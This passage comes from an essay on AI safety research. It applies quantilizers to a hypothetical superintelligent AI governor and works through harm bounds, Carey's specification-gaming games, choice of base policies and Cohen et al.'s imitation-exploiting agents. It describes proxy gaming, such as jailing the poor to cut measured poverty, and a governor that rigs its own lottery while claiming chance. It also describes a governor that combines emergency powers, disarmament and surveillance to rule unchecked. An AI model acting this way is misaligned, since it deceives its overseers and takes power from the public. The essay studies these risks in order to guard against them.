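Let D(p) be the probability that the base gives to a programme p, and Q(p) the probability that the quantilizer gives to it. The programmes that survive the cut have a total base probability of q. The quantilizer has to scale this total up to 1, so it divides each of their probabilities by q. The discarded programmes get zero, and a programme that straddles the cut gets something in between. For every programme, then,

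Q(p) ≤ D(p)/q.

Now multiply both sides by the programme's hidden cost C(p). Taylor assumes that hidden costs are never negative, so the inequality still holds. Adding up over all programmes gives the quantilizer's expected hidden cost on the left, and the base's expected hidden cost divided by q on the right:

E_Q[C] ≤ E_D[C]/q.

A 0.1-quantilizer's expected hidden harm is therefore at most 10 times the base's, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times the base's. The proof doesn't require knowing which programmes do the harm or why the proxy misses it. If the designers are confident that the base's expected hidden harm is at most k, the quantilizer's worst-case guarantee is an expected true value of at least E_Q[U] − k/q.

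Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human government would outlaw an opposition party, as the satisficing governor might. A 0.1-quantilizer will then do so with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000, however high the idea scores on the proxy. MIRI applies the same reasoning to handing the job to a separate maximizer, which a quantilizer is unlikely to do if that option has a very low probability in the base. *Embedded Agency* compares the method to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains a single rotten one.

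### A thousand programmes

An invented example shows how much protection the bound gives. A governor's base contains 1,000 equally likely programmes, with proxy scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. One programme has a hidden cost of 1,000 and the others have none, so the base's expected hidden cost is 1. The designers know this average but not which programme is harmful.

If the governor imitates the base, its average score is 50 and its expected hidden cost is 1, for a net value of 49. If it draws from the top 100 programmes, its average score is 95. In the worst case, the harmful programme is among those 100, and the governor has a 1 in 100 chance of adopting it. The expected hidden cost is then 10, so the guaranteed value is 85.

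| Method | Average proxy score | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (q = 1) | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| q = 0.5 | 75 | 2 | 73 |
| q = 0.14 | 93 | 7 | 86 |
| q = 0.1 | 95 | 10 | 85 |
| q = 0.01 | 99.5 | 100 | about 0 |
| Maximizer | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |

The top fraction q of the programmes has an average score of 100 − 50q and a possible hidden cost of up to 1/q, so the guaranteed value is 100 − 50q − 1/q. As q falls, the score rises at a constant rate of 50, while the possible hidden cost rises at a rate of 1/q². The guaranteed value is highest when the two rates are equal, at q = 1/√50, or about 0.14. Lowering q further adds more to the possible hidden cost than to the score.

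*Embedded Agency* warns that adjusting a quantilizer's risk level seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly. In the example, lowering q from 0.14 to 0.01 raises the average score from 93 to 99.5 but lowers the guarantee from 86 to just under zero. The governor's statistics would show only the improvement unless the harmful programme happened to be chosen, so a minister who judged the governor by them would keep asking for a smaller q.

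The designers also have to know roughly how much hidden harm ordinary programmes do. If the base's expected hidden harm were 10 rather than 1, a governor with q = 0.14 would guarantee only about 22, while imitation would guarantee 40. The best q would be about 0.45, with a guarantee of 55. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of how to estimate this quantity but doesn't answer it. A government would have to estimate the harm that existing kinds of law do in ways nobody measures.

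A better worst-case guarantee also doesn't ensure a better average. If the harmful programme is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, every method has an expected hidden cost of 1, and the maximizer does best, with 99. Even if the harmful programme is equally likely to be any of the top 100, the maximizer can expect 90 and the 0.1-quantilizer 85. The quantilizer does better only if the chance that the top programme is the harmful one exceeds 1.5 percent. The chance could easily be that high if the harm is what raises the programme's score, as when a governor lowers measured poverty by jailing the poor.

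### Why no other method has a better guarantee

Taylor also proved that quantilizing is optimal among methods whose expected hidden harm never exceeds 1/q times the base's, whichever programmes carry the harm. Suppose a rival method gives some programme p a probability S(p) greater than D(p)/q. If p is the only programme with hidden harm, the rival's expected hidden harm is S(p)/D(p) times the base's, which is over the limit. So a method that always keeps within the limit can't make any programme more than 1/q times as likely as the base does.

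Under that cap, the highest average score comes from giving the top-ranked programme as much probability as the cap allows, then doing the same for each programme down the ranking until the probabilities add up to 1. A quantilizer does this, so a quantilizer with the right q also gives the best guaranteed true value.

The theorem assumes that the designers know nothing about where the harm lies beyond its average over the base. They could do better with more information. If inspectors found that the harmful programme was one of the ten highest-scoring, the governor could skip those ten and adopt the eleventh, for a score of 99 and no hidden harm. If the designers knew that the proxy's errors grew quickly towards the top, they might cut off the top of the ranking as well as the bottom. This is slightly awkward for quantilization, because distrust of the top-scoring programmes was the reason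 for wanting a mild governor, and a quantilizer treats them no more cautiously than the others it keeps.

Developers of language models already use a similar method called best-of-N sampling, in which the model produces N answers and the system returns the one that a scoring model rates highest. A governor could likewise draw N programmes from the base and adopt the one that scores highest. No programme would become more than N times as likely as in the base, so the bound on hidden harm is the same as for a quantilizer with q = 1/N, but the average score is lower. With the thousand programmes, the best number of draws is nine, which guarantees about 81, compared with the quantilizer's 86.

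*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) gives two rules for choosing N from data. The first picks the N with the highest estimated value, and the second picks the N whose improvement over the original model has the highest lower confidence bound, returning to N = 1 if the data don't support any improvement. A governor's designers could adopt the second rule and have the governor imitate human governments until they had evidence that stronger selection was better. But they would need data on the true value of programmes, and the governor's data leave out the hidden costs.

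It is also unclear how to build a quantilizer. LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls it more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, and a researcher commenting on Forethought's newsletter says that training one is an open problem. If a governor could sample from the base distribution, it could approximate the method by drawing 1,000 programmes, ranking them and picking one of the top 100 at random. The guarantee would then depend on how closely the samples matched the real base distribution.

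### When the proxy also misses good things

The proof of the bound assumes that hidden costs are never negative, so the proxy may leave out harms but not benefits. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines what happens without this assumption. Specification-gaming means scoring well on a stated goal in a way the designer didn't want. Carey gives each option an implicit reward, the value that the proxy leaves out, which can be positive or negative. He still assumes that the average implicit reward over the base is at least −k.

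In his first case, the implicit reward has an upper limit c. Taylor's assumption is the special case where c is zero. Quantilizing still has the best guarantee for any c, but the guarantee falls to

E_Q[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q.

Even small uncounted benefits can greatly weaken the guarantee. If each of the thousand programmes could have an uncounted benefit of up to 5 points, the guarantee at q = 0.1 would fall from 85 to 40. In the worst case, 999 programmes have the full benefit and the remaining one does nearly 6,000 points of harm. The average harm over the base is still 1, because the benefits offset most of the damage, but the quantilizer is ten times as likely as the base to pick the harmful programme. The designers would have to raise q to about 0.35, which would guarantee 70. If uncounted benefits could reach 49 points, about half the range of the scores, no q would guarantee more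 than plain imitation.

In the second case, the implicit reward has a lower limit but no upper limit, so a programme can do a limited amount of hidden harm and any amount of hidden good. Carey proves that no method can then guarantee more than the better of maximizing and imitating. Suppose hidden harm can't exceed 60 points. The maximizer guarantees 40 and the imitator 49. A 0.1-quantilizer guarantees only 35, because all 100 of its programmes might do 60 points of harm while benefits elsewhere in the base keep the average down. This result depends on the hidden benefits. If there are none, and hidden harm can't exceed 20 points, the maximizer guarantees 80 and a quantilizer with q = 0.14 still guarantees 86.

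If there is no limit on either the harm or the good an option might do, only imitating the base has any guarantee. Every other method picks some option more often than the base does and another less often. The first might do enormous harm and the second enormous good, so that the two cancel out in the base but not under the new method, which could then do arbitrarily badly.

### Unforeseen goods in a free society

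There seems to be no useful limit on the hidden harm a government programme could do, since a bad enough one could destroy the country. It is harder to tell whether the hidden benefits have a limit.

Free societies regularly produce things that nobody was aiming for. Penicillin came from a mould that drifted into Alexander Fleming's laboratory dish in 1928, and nobody could have found that benefit of leaving bacteriologists alone in the statistics from 1927. Human governments leave a great deal alone, sometimes on principle and sometimes because they never got round to regulating it. A proxy can't include the value of inventions that nobody has imagined, so the most permissive programmes may score badly, and a 0.1-quantilizer discards the 90 percent of programmes with the lowest scores.

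Suppose one low-scoring programme has an uncounted benefit of 100,000 and one high-scoring programme has a hidden harm of 101,000. Averaged over the base, these two effects still amount to a harm of 1, so imitation is still worth 49. The 0.1-quantilizer has no chance of picking the beneficial programme and a 1 in 100 chance of picking the harmful one, so its expected value is −915. MIRI reports that Taylor herself found a similar weakness in quantilizers, which behave poorly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

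The designers could repair the proof by estimating gross hidden harm, without subtracting any benefits. Gross harm can't be negative, so the bound holds again. But gross harm averages 101 over this base, and with so much harm in ordinary programmes the formula gives q = 1, which is imitation.

All this concerns the worst case. If every programme in the base left inventors equally free, a quantilizer would lose none of their inventions. It would also lose little in fields such as bridge inspection or the payment of pensions, where it is hard to imagine an uncounted benefit worth half the range of the scores, though such a benefit is easy to imagine in laws on speech, schooling or research. Taylor's assumption therefore seems reasonable for some parts of government and doubtful for a programme that covers everything. The designers could quantilize only in the parts where the assumption is reasonable,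 but if the governor makes a separate draw in each field, the harms of those choices can combine.

### Three games from 2019

Researchers have tested quantilizers only in small settings. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers an agent that sees false rewards in some states of its environment. A maximizer may stay in one of those states permanently. The quantilizing agent chooses at random among states whose observed reward passes a threshold, so it does well if few of those states give false rewards. It may get much less observed reward than the maximizer, but often more true reward.

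Carey tried the idea on three computer games, each with a deliberately faulty proxy for the true objective. In the first, a car sits between two hills and should reach the finish line on the right as quickly as possible, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right at each moment. In the second, a simulated robot should hop forward without falling, but the proxy rewards it for leaning forward at the ankle. The third is a pinball game in which a player can trap the ball between two bumpers and score indefinitely. The proxy is the game score, and the true objective is that score minus a penalty for time spent on this trick.

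Carey compared three kinds of agent in each game. One used reinforcement learning to maximize the proxy, another imitated recordings of human play, and the quantilizers imitated only the recordings with the highest proxy scores. The maximizers all gamed the proxy. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers on the true objective in all three games.

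The quantilizers compared less favourably with the imitator. In the hopping game, the quantilizer that learned from the top 1 percent of recordings did substantially better than the imitator, but those with larger values of q did hardly any better. In the car and pinball games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks is true of the maximizers but not of imitation.

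The results don't match the theory very well either. Quantilizing had a guarantee only in pinball, because there the penalty could only lower the score, yet quantilizers did best at hopping. A shortage of examples may be one reason. Carey had 380 recordings of pinball, so the top 1 percent would be about four games, very little for a neural network to learn from. He also points out that his agents only approximated the quantilizer in the theorem. These were small networks by the standards of 2026, and a superintelligent governor would have little trouble copying a pinball player. Still, the experiments illustrate that copying only the good examples can work worse than copying all of them, even when many are mediocre.

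### Why the guarantee needs a lottery

The random choice matters because a rule that always selects the same programme could always select a harmful one. Suppose a governor always adopts the fiftieth-best of the thousand programmes, which scores about 95, the same as the average of the top 100. If that programme is the harmful one, its true value is about −905, slightly worse than the maximizer's worst case. Carey notes that agents that maximize a weighted sum of the proxy score and similarity to human behaviour have the same problem, because they too can settle on a single option.

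If one of the top 100 programmes is harmful and is equally likely to hold any rank, always choosing the fiftieth-best carries the same 1 in 100 risk as drawing at random. The random draw helps when the harmful programme is more likely to hold the rank that the fixed rule picks, and in politics somebody will usually try to arrange that. A mining company that knew the governor always took the fiftieth-best programme could try to get its favourite ranked fiftieth. If the governor instead drew at random from the top 100, getting the programme onto the list would give the company only a 1 percent chance.

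The harmful programme is just as harmful when a lottery selects it. In the worst case, the 0.1-quantilizer's 85 is an average of 99 outcomes worth about 95 and one worth about −900, and the country gets only one of them. People who care more about avoiding catastrophe than about the average might want a larger q than the formula recommends. Raising q from 0.1 to 0.5 would reduce the largest possible chance of catastrophe from 1 in 100 to 1 in 500, but would also lower the average score by 20 points.

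The draw also has to be random. A governor that controlled its own random-number generator could choose the programme it preferred and report that the programme had been drawn by chance. It would be safer for people to draw one of 100 numbered balls by hand, on television.

### Telling citizens why they got this programme

Suppose the draw selects a programme that closes the hospital in a small town, and the residents ask why. The true reason is that 100 programmes scored above 90 and this one was drawn at random. States already use lotteries to select people for juries and military drafts, but not to choose the laws those people serve under. *Social Randomization* describes the deliberate use of chance in public affairs as an idea that recurs in academic discussion but has remained marginal and mostly speculative. The governor therefore could not point to an established practice, and its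 designers would have to adapt arguments that philosophers developed for smaller lotteries.

Peter Stone's book *The Luck of the Draw* offers the most suitable one. Stone argues that a lottery is appropriate when it is essential to keep bad reasons from affecting a decision about who gets what. He calls this its sanitizing effect. A lottery also keeps out good reasons, so he recommends it only when the bad reasons it excludes outweigh the good ones.

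For the governor, the good reasons are the real differences in merit among the top 100 programmes, and the bad reasons are the errors and lobbying that might have pushed a harmful programme into first place. A quantilizer uses the proxy to narrow 1,000 programmes to 100, then ignores both kinds of reason by choosing among those 100 at random. The chosen programme scores an average of 5 points less than the top one. In the worst case, the lottery lowers the expected hidden cost from 1,000 to 10, so Stone's test favours it if people take the worst case seriously. The residents could still reply that nobody has identified an error in this ranking, and that they are losing a hospital because of a suspicion.

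Fairness is a weaker defence. *The equality of lotteries* (Saunders, 2008) discusses a lottery for school places in Brighton and Hove, England, that caused considerable public outcry. Saunders defends such lotteries, arguing that people with equal claims to a good should have equal chances of getting it.

Giving each programme an equal chance of being drawn doesn't give people equal chances, and people, unlike programmes, have claims to fairness. If 80 of the 100 programmes close small-town hospitals and none closes a city hospital, small towns face an 80 percent risk and cities face none. The designers could calculate each group's chance of a serious loss before the draw and require the governor to correct large imbalances, such as by adding an ambulance station to every programme that closes a hospital. Saunders also argues that people may have reason to prefer a constructed lottery to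 a "natural" one that they suspect of bias. That argument does apply here, since accidents of timing and access already affect which laws a country gets, and well-connected people can often arrange the timing and access they want.

The designers might hope to answer the residents by publishing the 100 programmes, their scores, the base probabilities, the reason for the chosen q, and a recording of the draw. Anyone could then check that the adopted programme was on the list and that nobody rigged the draw. If publication came early enough, doctors and local councils could also look for harms that the proxy misses. But a superintelligent governor's programmes could be too complicated for them to assess, which is Rost's worry about legitimacy.

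Publication would also create pressure for a second draw, because the residents could see every programme that would have kept their hospital open. Suppose a parliament may reject the result and draw again until it gets one of its ten favourites. Each of those ten then has a 1 in 10 chance, which is 100 times its probability in the base. The largest expected hidden cost rises from 10 to 100, which is roughly the guarantee of a 0.01-quantilizer. Objections do less damage if people raise them before the draw, because the governor can replace each programme that the parliament strikes off with the next one down the ranking. The list then always has 100 programmes, so none gets more than a 1 in 100 chance and the bound stays at 10.

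None of this is a reason for these residents in particular to bear the loss. They have to live with the result, and it may be little comfort that the lottery was a good bet for the country before anyone knew the outcome. A maximizer would also owe them an explanation, and its only one would be that the closure belonged to the programme with the top score on a measure its designers knew to be partly wrong. Compensation would probably help the town more than either explanation. If the published list includes what each programme's losers will receive, the residents can judge the terms while they can still object.

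## Which policies the governor should draw from

A quantilizer's hidden harm is limited to a multiple of the hidden harm in its base, so the guarantee is worthless if the base is dangerous. In a survey of research problems, Taylor and colleagues (2016) call the choice of base the main problem with quantilizers. A random draw from the whole base has to be safe, and a random draw from its top 1 percent has to be likely to solve the problem. These requirements conflict because the most cautious collections of policies are the least likely to contain a solution to a hard problem.

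To meet the safety requirement, Carey explains, designers must teach by example anything they leave out of the written objective. If no parliament in the base has ever banned weddings, the governor will not ban them either, even if its proxy gives weddings no value. But if those parliaments neglected lonely people as the proxy does, the base offers lonely people no protection.

*Another view of quantilizers* states the requirement in terms of the proxy's accuracy. The proxy must not overestimate the true objective by much on average across the base, though it may be wildly wrong about rare options. In this version the agent may also do nothing, and it acts only if quantilizing guarantees a value above zero. A government cannot do nothing in this sense, because existing laws stay in force. Its nearest equivalent is to keep current law whenever no draw has a better guarantee.

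### Four candidates

Nobody seems to have worked out a base for a whole government, so the comparison below applies the theory to four obvious candidates.

| Base | What it leaves out | Disasters it contains | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies past governments adopted | Anything no government has tried | Wars, famines, slavery | Whoever selects and weights the records |
| Policies a present legislature would propose | Ideas that would cost a party votes or donations | Laws passed in a panic, laws against unpopular minorities | The parties and their lobbyists |
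| Policies a citizens' assembly would approve | Anything the members can't assess in the time they have | Mistakes in the expert briefings, harm to foreigners and future generations | The organizers who choose the question, the experts and the shortlist |
| Continuing current law | All reform | The harms of existing law, and slow problems it ignores | Past legislators |

Lobbyists can't change what past governments did, but people can still dispute how much weight each government should get in the base distribution. If every year of every government's rule counts equally, much of the distribution will come from kings and emperors. Counting only democracies since 1950 would exclude many of the worst disasters, but also much of the variety.

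If the governor draws from a legislature's bills and treats them all as serious options, it might enact one whose sponsor was counting on its defeat. Legislators introduce some bills that they expect to fail, to please supporters or embarrass opponents. Weighting each bill by its chance of passing would mostly solve this problem.

A citizens' assembly is a randomly chosen group of residents who hear evidence, discuss a question and then vote. It can approve or reject a policy, but somebody else has to write the policies and assign each one a probability. If the governor writes them, the base consists of its own ideas, filtered by people it may be able to persuade of almost anything. The assembly is more useful for filtering proposals that people wrote.

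Current law is a single programme, so a quantilizer that used it as the whole base would choose it every time, whatever the value of q. The designers would have to add variants, such as versions with small amendments. People already live with the harms of current law and can complain about them, which makes those harms easier to estimate than those of a new programme. But some harms of current law have yet to arrive, such as a pension fund running out of money in twenty years.

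### How much disaster a base can contain

Only some of the wars and famines in the historical record are harms that the proxy would miss. If the proxy counts deaths, and the governor correctly predicts that a programme will starve a province, the programme will score badly and the quantilizer will probably discard it. The dangerous disasters are those that score well. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials reported harvests far above the real ones, and the state took grain based on those reports while millions of people starved. A proxy that measured reported grain output would have ranked that programme near the top.

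The example of the thousand programmes shows how much hidden harm of this kind a base can contain before selection stops being worthwhile. Let B be the range of the proxy scores, spread evenly from 0 to B, and let k be the base's expected hidden cost. The guaranteed value, which was 100 − 50q − 1/q in the original example, becomes

B − Bq/2 − k/q.

As before, the best q makes the two rates of change equal, here B/2 and k/q²:

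q = √(2k/B).

When k reaches half of B, the best q is 1, so the governor should discard nothing and imitate the base. A larger k would put q above 1, which is impossible, so imitation remains the best choice. Substituting the best q into the guarantee gives B(1 − q), which is zero when q = 1. If scores run from 0 to 100, one programme in a hundred with a hidden cost of 5,000 is enough to bring k to half of B. The governor's best option is then to choose a past programme at random, which guarantees no more than a harmless programme with the lowest possible score.

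Designers could delete the known disasters from the history. If that reduced the expected hidden cost from 50 to 1, the guarantee would return to 86. But designers can delete only what they recognize as a disaster, and they might remove every war while leaving in the decades when governments allowed lead in petrol. Diluting the history doesn't work very well either. If a tenth of the base came from unedited history and the rest from a base with an expected hidden cost of 1, the combined expected hidden cost would be 5.9 and the guarantee would be about 66.

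An assembly can help because its members may notice harms that the proxy omits. Suppose it rejects nine tenths of the harmful programmes and a third of the harmless ones, whatever their scores. The expected hidden cost of a base would then fall from 1 to about 0.15, and the guarantee would rise from 86 to over 94. A combination of the candidates therefore looks better than any one of them. People would draft the proposals, an assembly would remove those it finds unacceptable, and current law would stay in force if no draw had a better guarantee. The assembly will be worse at spotting harms, and so help less, when the programmes are complicated or the victims live elsewhere.

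### Problems no government has faced

If a new fungus destroyed cereal crops worldwide, the best response might be to convert paper mills to make sugar from wood, which no government has done on the necessary scale. A base distribution drawn from history would contain rationing, price controls and food export bans. The top tenth of these might be excellent rationing schemes, but rationing cannot feed people once the grain is gone.

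If the paper-mill programme is missing from the base, the quantilizer will never choose it. If a legislature would propose it one time in a million, a 0.1-quantilizer will choose it at most one time in 100,000. To give it an even chance, the designers would have to lower q to two in a million, which would raise the limit on expected hidden harm to 500,000 times that of the base.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky raises this problem in general terms. According to Arbital, he objects that if good long-run outcomes are very improbable given the status quo, a quantilizer would probably aim at something short of them. The article describes the quantilizer as playing against an adversary who can make any improbable outcome terrible, so the quantilizer avoids steering the future too narrowly, even towards an outcome that looks extremely good. For example, a quantilizer that drew on the practice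 of governments in 1700 would hardly ever have abolished slavery, because very few governments then would have done so.

This objection is strong against a base of past policies or current law, but weaker against one that allows for study and debate. The designers could ask what an assembly would approve after engineers had spent a month studying the fungus. The paper mills might then be a fairly common proposal. But nobody would have lived under the programme, so its safety would depend on how well the engineers and the assembly could judge it in advance.

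A real assembly can't meet a thousand times about the fungus, so the governor would have to predict what the assembly would approve. A perfect prediction might give nearly all the probability to one response, leaving the quantilizer almost nothing to select from. The designers could restore some variety by asking for predictions under small changes, such as a different order of speakers or different witnesses.

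Imperfect predictions have another fault. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that maximize a reward while staying close to a learned imitation of trusted people. Developers of language models use this method, which is closely related to quantilizing. The method measures closeness by KL divergence, which is roughly how much evidence an observer would get, from watching the agent act, that it was the agent and not the imitation.

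The paper assumes an ideal imitator that considers every computable theory of how the trusted people behave, and gives simpler theories more credence. One theory might be that members of the assembly always vote as they have in the past. Another might be that they do so until a fungus destroys the cereal crop, and then vote for whatever gets the highest proxy score. The second theory takes longer to state, so it starts with less credence, but records from before the fungus fit both theories equally well and so never lower its credence relative to the first. Once the fungus appears, an agent can act on the second theory and still count as close to the imitation, even if no real member would vote that way.

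Cohen and colleagues prove that the divergence needed for near-maximal reward is then less than a limit set by the length of a short computer program that describes the objective, the new event and a number that fixes the target score. More training data helps very little. It makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. In an experiment with a language model, an agent exploited its imitation's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour. The researchers call the result bad but not catastrophic, and acknowledge that the experiment doesn't confirm every step of the theory.

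A quantilizer has some protection here because, with q = 0.1, it can make any action at most ten times as likely as it is under the base distribution. A theory with one-in-a-billion credence therefore poses little danger in a single draw. The more serious problem is that an uncertain imitator assigns non-negligible probability to things people would never do. If the predicted assembly has a 1 in 1,000 chance of suspending elections during the famine, and the real assembly has none, a 0.1-quantilizer could have a 1 in 100 chance of suspending them.

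As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. They show that this would avoid the problem in theory, but the ideal version is impossible to compute, and they lack the tools to test it. A governor built this way would call a real assembly when something unprecedented happened, which would give up some of the speed that made a governor attractive. They point out that developers of self-driving cars keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets, so the loss of speed is probably greater than it first appears.

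### The same law with perfect enforcement

The proof of the quantilizer's bound assumes that a policy does the same hidden harm whoever carries it out, which is a poor assumption for a superintelligent governor. Suppose a law requires phone companies to keep records of where their customers go, and allows the police to search those records when investigating any offence. The police have enough staff for 10,000 searches a year, which they use mostly on murders and kidnappings. Under the same law, a superintelligent governor could search everyone's records every minute, fine every illegally parked driver and identify every journalist's source.

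Suppose the law has a hidden cost of 2 when the police enforce it and 200 when the governor does, and its probability in the base is 1 in 20. It contributes 0.1 to the base's expected hidden cost, so the designers expect it to contribute at most 1 to a 0.1-quantilizer's. If the law is among the highest-scoring policies, the governor may adopt it with a probability of one half. Its actual contribution is then 100, a hundred times the limit the designers expected.

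A policy's description therefore has to include how the government carries it out: who authorizes a search, how many searches take place, how many offenders escape, and how long people have to appeal. Constant surveillance of everybody then becomes a separate policy, which has zero probability in a historical base because no human government has ever managed it. The governor could still adopt the phone-records law, but it would have to leave the searches to the police or carry out only about as many as they would.

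A strict historical base would also exclude some welcome improvements. No government has ever paid every benefit to everyone entitled to it, so the governor would have to leave some people unpaid. The designers could ask an assembly to approve better enforcement of a law separately from the law itself, starting with benefits. They would need to be more careful with punishments. Legislators may set a fine high because the police catch few offenders, and the same fine becomes far harsher when the governor catches them all. Weak enforcement has also helped people change bad laws. Where the police largely ignored bans on homosexuality, gay people could meet, organize and eventually persuade others to repeal the bans.

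### What people propose once the governor is choosing

A base that describes a legislature's proposals before the governor arrives may not describe them afterwards, because parties can change what they submit. Suppose a party's favourite bill is one of a thousand equally likely proposals, and its members submit 99 more copies with trivial changes. The 100 versions now make up about 9 percent of the 1,099 proposals in the base. If they also score highest, a 0.1-quantilizer has about a 91 percent chance of adopting one of them. The designers could count near-identical bills as one, but they would then need a similarity test that a good drafter couldn't evade.

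The party could also write its bills to score well on the proxy. Legislators who care only about winning the draw might propose lowering the median income, which lowers the poverty line, instead of proposing things that reduce poverty. The guarantee assumes that proposers don't exploit the proxy's errors too often. If they do, the base's expected hidden cost rises, and the q that the designers chose from old data is too small.

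The governor can also change the base without anyone trying to manipulate it. Suppose it regularly updates its picture of what governments do, and its own decisions gradually replace the older records. It begins with a thousand programmes and draws from the top 100. After the first update, the base contains only those 100, so it draws from the top 10. After the second, the base contains only those 10, so it picks the top one, which a maximizer would have chosen at the start. Each draw satisfies the bound relative to its own base, but by the third draw the hidden harm could be up to a thousand times that of the original base.

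The simplest precaution is to fix the base at a date before the governor takes power. This prevents later legislators from manipulating it and stops the governor from learning from itself. But a base fixed in 2030 may contain few policies suited to the problems of 2080. The designers could update it with policies from countries that people still govern, for as long as there are any, provided those countries don't simply copy the governor's laws.

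### Whether a quantilizer is just a weak maximizer

Some critics argue that quantilizing amounts to maximizing with only a few bits of choice. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options, so picking one option out of eight takes three bits. A quantilizer narrows its base distribution by a factor of 1/q, which takes log₂(1/q) bits, or about 3.3 bits for q = 0.1 and 6.6 for q = 0.01.

These critics argue that a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ should do about as well as a maximizer limited to plans of n bits, because a plan that takes n bits to describe turns up roughly once in every 2ⁿ random plans. Conversely, a list of somewhat more than 2ⁿ random plans will probably include one from the top 2⁻ⁿ of all plans, and the maximizer can identify that plan by its position on the list in about n bits. The two methods are then equivalent, give or take a fixed number of bits. The critics conclude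 that quantilizing adds nothing to the older idea of controlling an AI by restricting its output, which MIRI's researchers had already found unsatisfactory.

The reply is that the argument assumes a base of random plans. Random commands to a robot's motors would mostly make it twitch on the floor, so only a tiny q would produce a cup of coffee. If the base instead consists of attempts by people steering the robot by remote control, and half of them succeed, drawing from the top quarter takes only two bits and produces coffee every time. It is also about as safe as letting people steer, because the two bits only select among things that people might have done anyway. Likewise, 3.3 bits of choice among bills that a parliament would pass is very different from 3.3 bits of choice among random strings of legal text.

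This reply supports the safety of quantilizing but requires accepting that the governor's intelligence adds little to each draw. If the proxy scores in the base follow a bell curve, the top 10 percent average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, the top 1 percent 2.67, and the top millionth about 4.95. Drawing from the top 1 percent instead of the top 10 percent raises the average score by less than one standard deviation while allowing ten times as much hidden harm.

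*Quantilizers and Generative Models* reaches a similar conclusion about quantilizers that sample from a generative model, a system that produces new examples resembling its training data. Such a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model to the extent that it is more powerful, and its sampling takes a lot of computation. The computation matters less to a superintelligent governor that chooses a programme once a year. The extra danger may also be worth accepting. In the original example of a thousand programmes, quantilizing raised the guaranteed value from 49 to 86 because the base was fairly safe and its programmes varied widely in quality. Imitation is better when the base is dangerous or its programmes are all about equally good.

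### Where the harmful programmes lie

A quantilizer can choose badly even from a base with an acceptable average if the harmful programmes rank near the top. Suppose that, of a thousand programmes, 900 are mediocre and score 40, 90 are good and score 80, and ten exploit the proxy and score 95. The first two groups do no hidden harm, but each of the last ten does hidden harm of 200, so its true value is −105.

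| Method | Average true value |
|---|---|
| Imitation (q = 1) | about 42 |
| q = 0.5 | about 44 |
| q = 0.1 | about 62 |
| q = 0.01 | −105 |

A quantilizer with q = 0.5 includes too many mediocre programmes, and one with q = 0.01 chooses only among the ten harmful ones. The designers have to put the cutoff between the mediocre programmes and the harmful ones, but the governor has only the scores, which don't show where the harm begins. If the 90 good programmes were as mediocre as the other 900, no cutoff would work. Every high score would come from exploiting the proxy, and a 0.1-quantilizer would average about 26, compared with 39 for imitation. The designers would then need a better proxy, because making the governor milder could only reduce the damage done with the existing one.

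The governor could instead draw from all programmes that score within some percentage of the highest. This excludes the many mediocre programmes, but the remaining ones are more likely to all be harmful. With a margin of 5 percent, the governor would choose among the ten that exploit the proxy. With a margin of 20 percent, it would choose among the top 100 and average about 62.

The designers could improve the odds by making sure that a safe programme can score nearly as well as any other. They might cap the score for reducing poverty at the level a well-funded child benefit can reach, and set up the offices and payment systems it needs before the governor takes over. If one version of the benefit is safe and scores close to the cap, the same is probably true of many similar versions, so a draw from near the top has a good chance of selecting one. Because the cap fixes the highest possible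 score, the designers also know what "within 5 percent of the top" means before the governor starts searching. They still have to be right that the child benefit is safe. They also have to think of such a programme in advance, which they could do for poverty but probably not for the fungus.

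## Many decisions, delegated powers and successors

The quantilizer's bound covers a single draw, but a governor makes thousands of decisions, from tax rates to the site of the next clinic. If it quantilizes each one with q = 0.1, each may cause up to ten times the expected hidden harm of a draw from the base distribution. The effect on total harm depends on whether the decisions cause harm separately or in combination.

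### Harms that add up

Suppose each decision does some hidden harm that doesn't depend on the governor's other decisions. Expected harms add, so the governor's expected total is at most 1/q times the base's. If a thousand decisions a year each have an expected hidden harm of 0.01 points under the base, the expected total is 10 points a year under the base and at most 100 under a 0.1-quantilizer.

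This holds even if the harms tend to happen together, say in the same recession. But it assumes that the governor's earlier choices don't make the later bases less safe. If the governor dismisses the food inspectors in January, an ordinary farming law in June may do more harm than the designers estimated.

Repetition also makes the lottery less of a gamble, because good and bad luck mostly average out over a thousand draws. That helps only if the country survives the bad draws. Suppose each decision has a 1 in 1,000 chance of irreversible disaster under the base, and quantilizing raises it to 1 in 100. After 100 decisions, a country that followed the base has about a 90 percent chance of having avoided disaster, and a country with the quantilizer has about a 37 percent chance. The quantilizer's 63 percent risk is still within its bound of ten times the base's risk of about 10 percent, but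 the bound gives little protection over that many decisions.

### Harms that need several decisions

Suppose no single decision does any hidden harm, but three together would let the governor rule unchecked: emergency powers, the disarmament of every rival force, and mass surveillance. Each might score well in its own field, because emergency powers speed up disaster relief, disarmament reduces shootings, and surveillance helps solve crimes. Suppose also that human governments adopt each independently with probability 1 in 100. The base then contains all three with probability one in a million.

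If the governor quantilizes each decision separately with q = 0.1, it can adopt each power with a probability of up to 1 in 10, and all three with a probability of up to 1 in 1,000. In general, each choice can be up to 1/q times as probable as in the base distribution, so a series of n choices can be up to (1/q)ⁿ times as probable. For ten decisions with q = 0.1, that is a factor of ten billion.

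The table assumes that the combination has a hidden cost of one million, on the scale where proxy scores run from 0 to 100.

| Method | Largest chance of all three powers | Largest expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the base | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| One draw for the whole programme, q = 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
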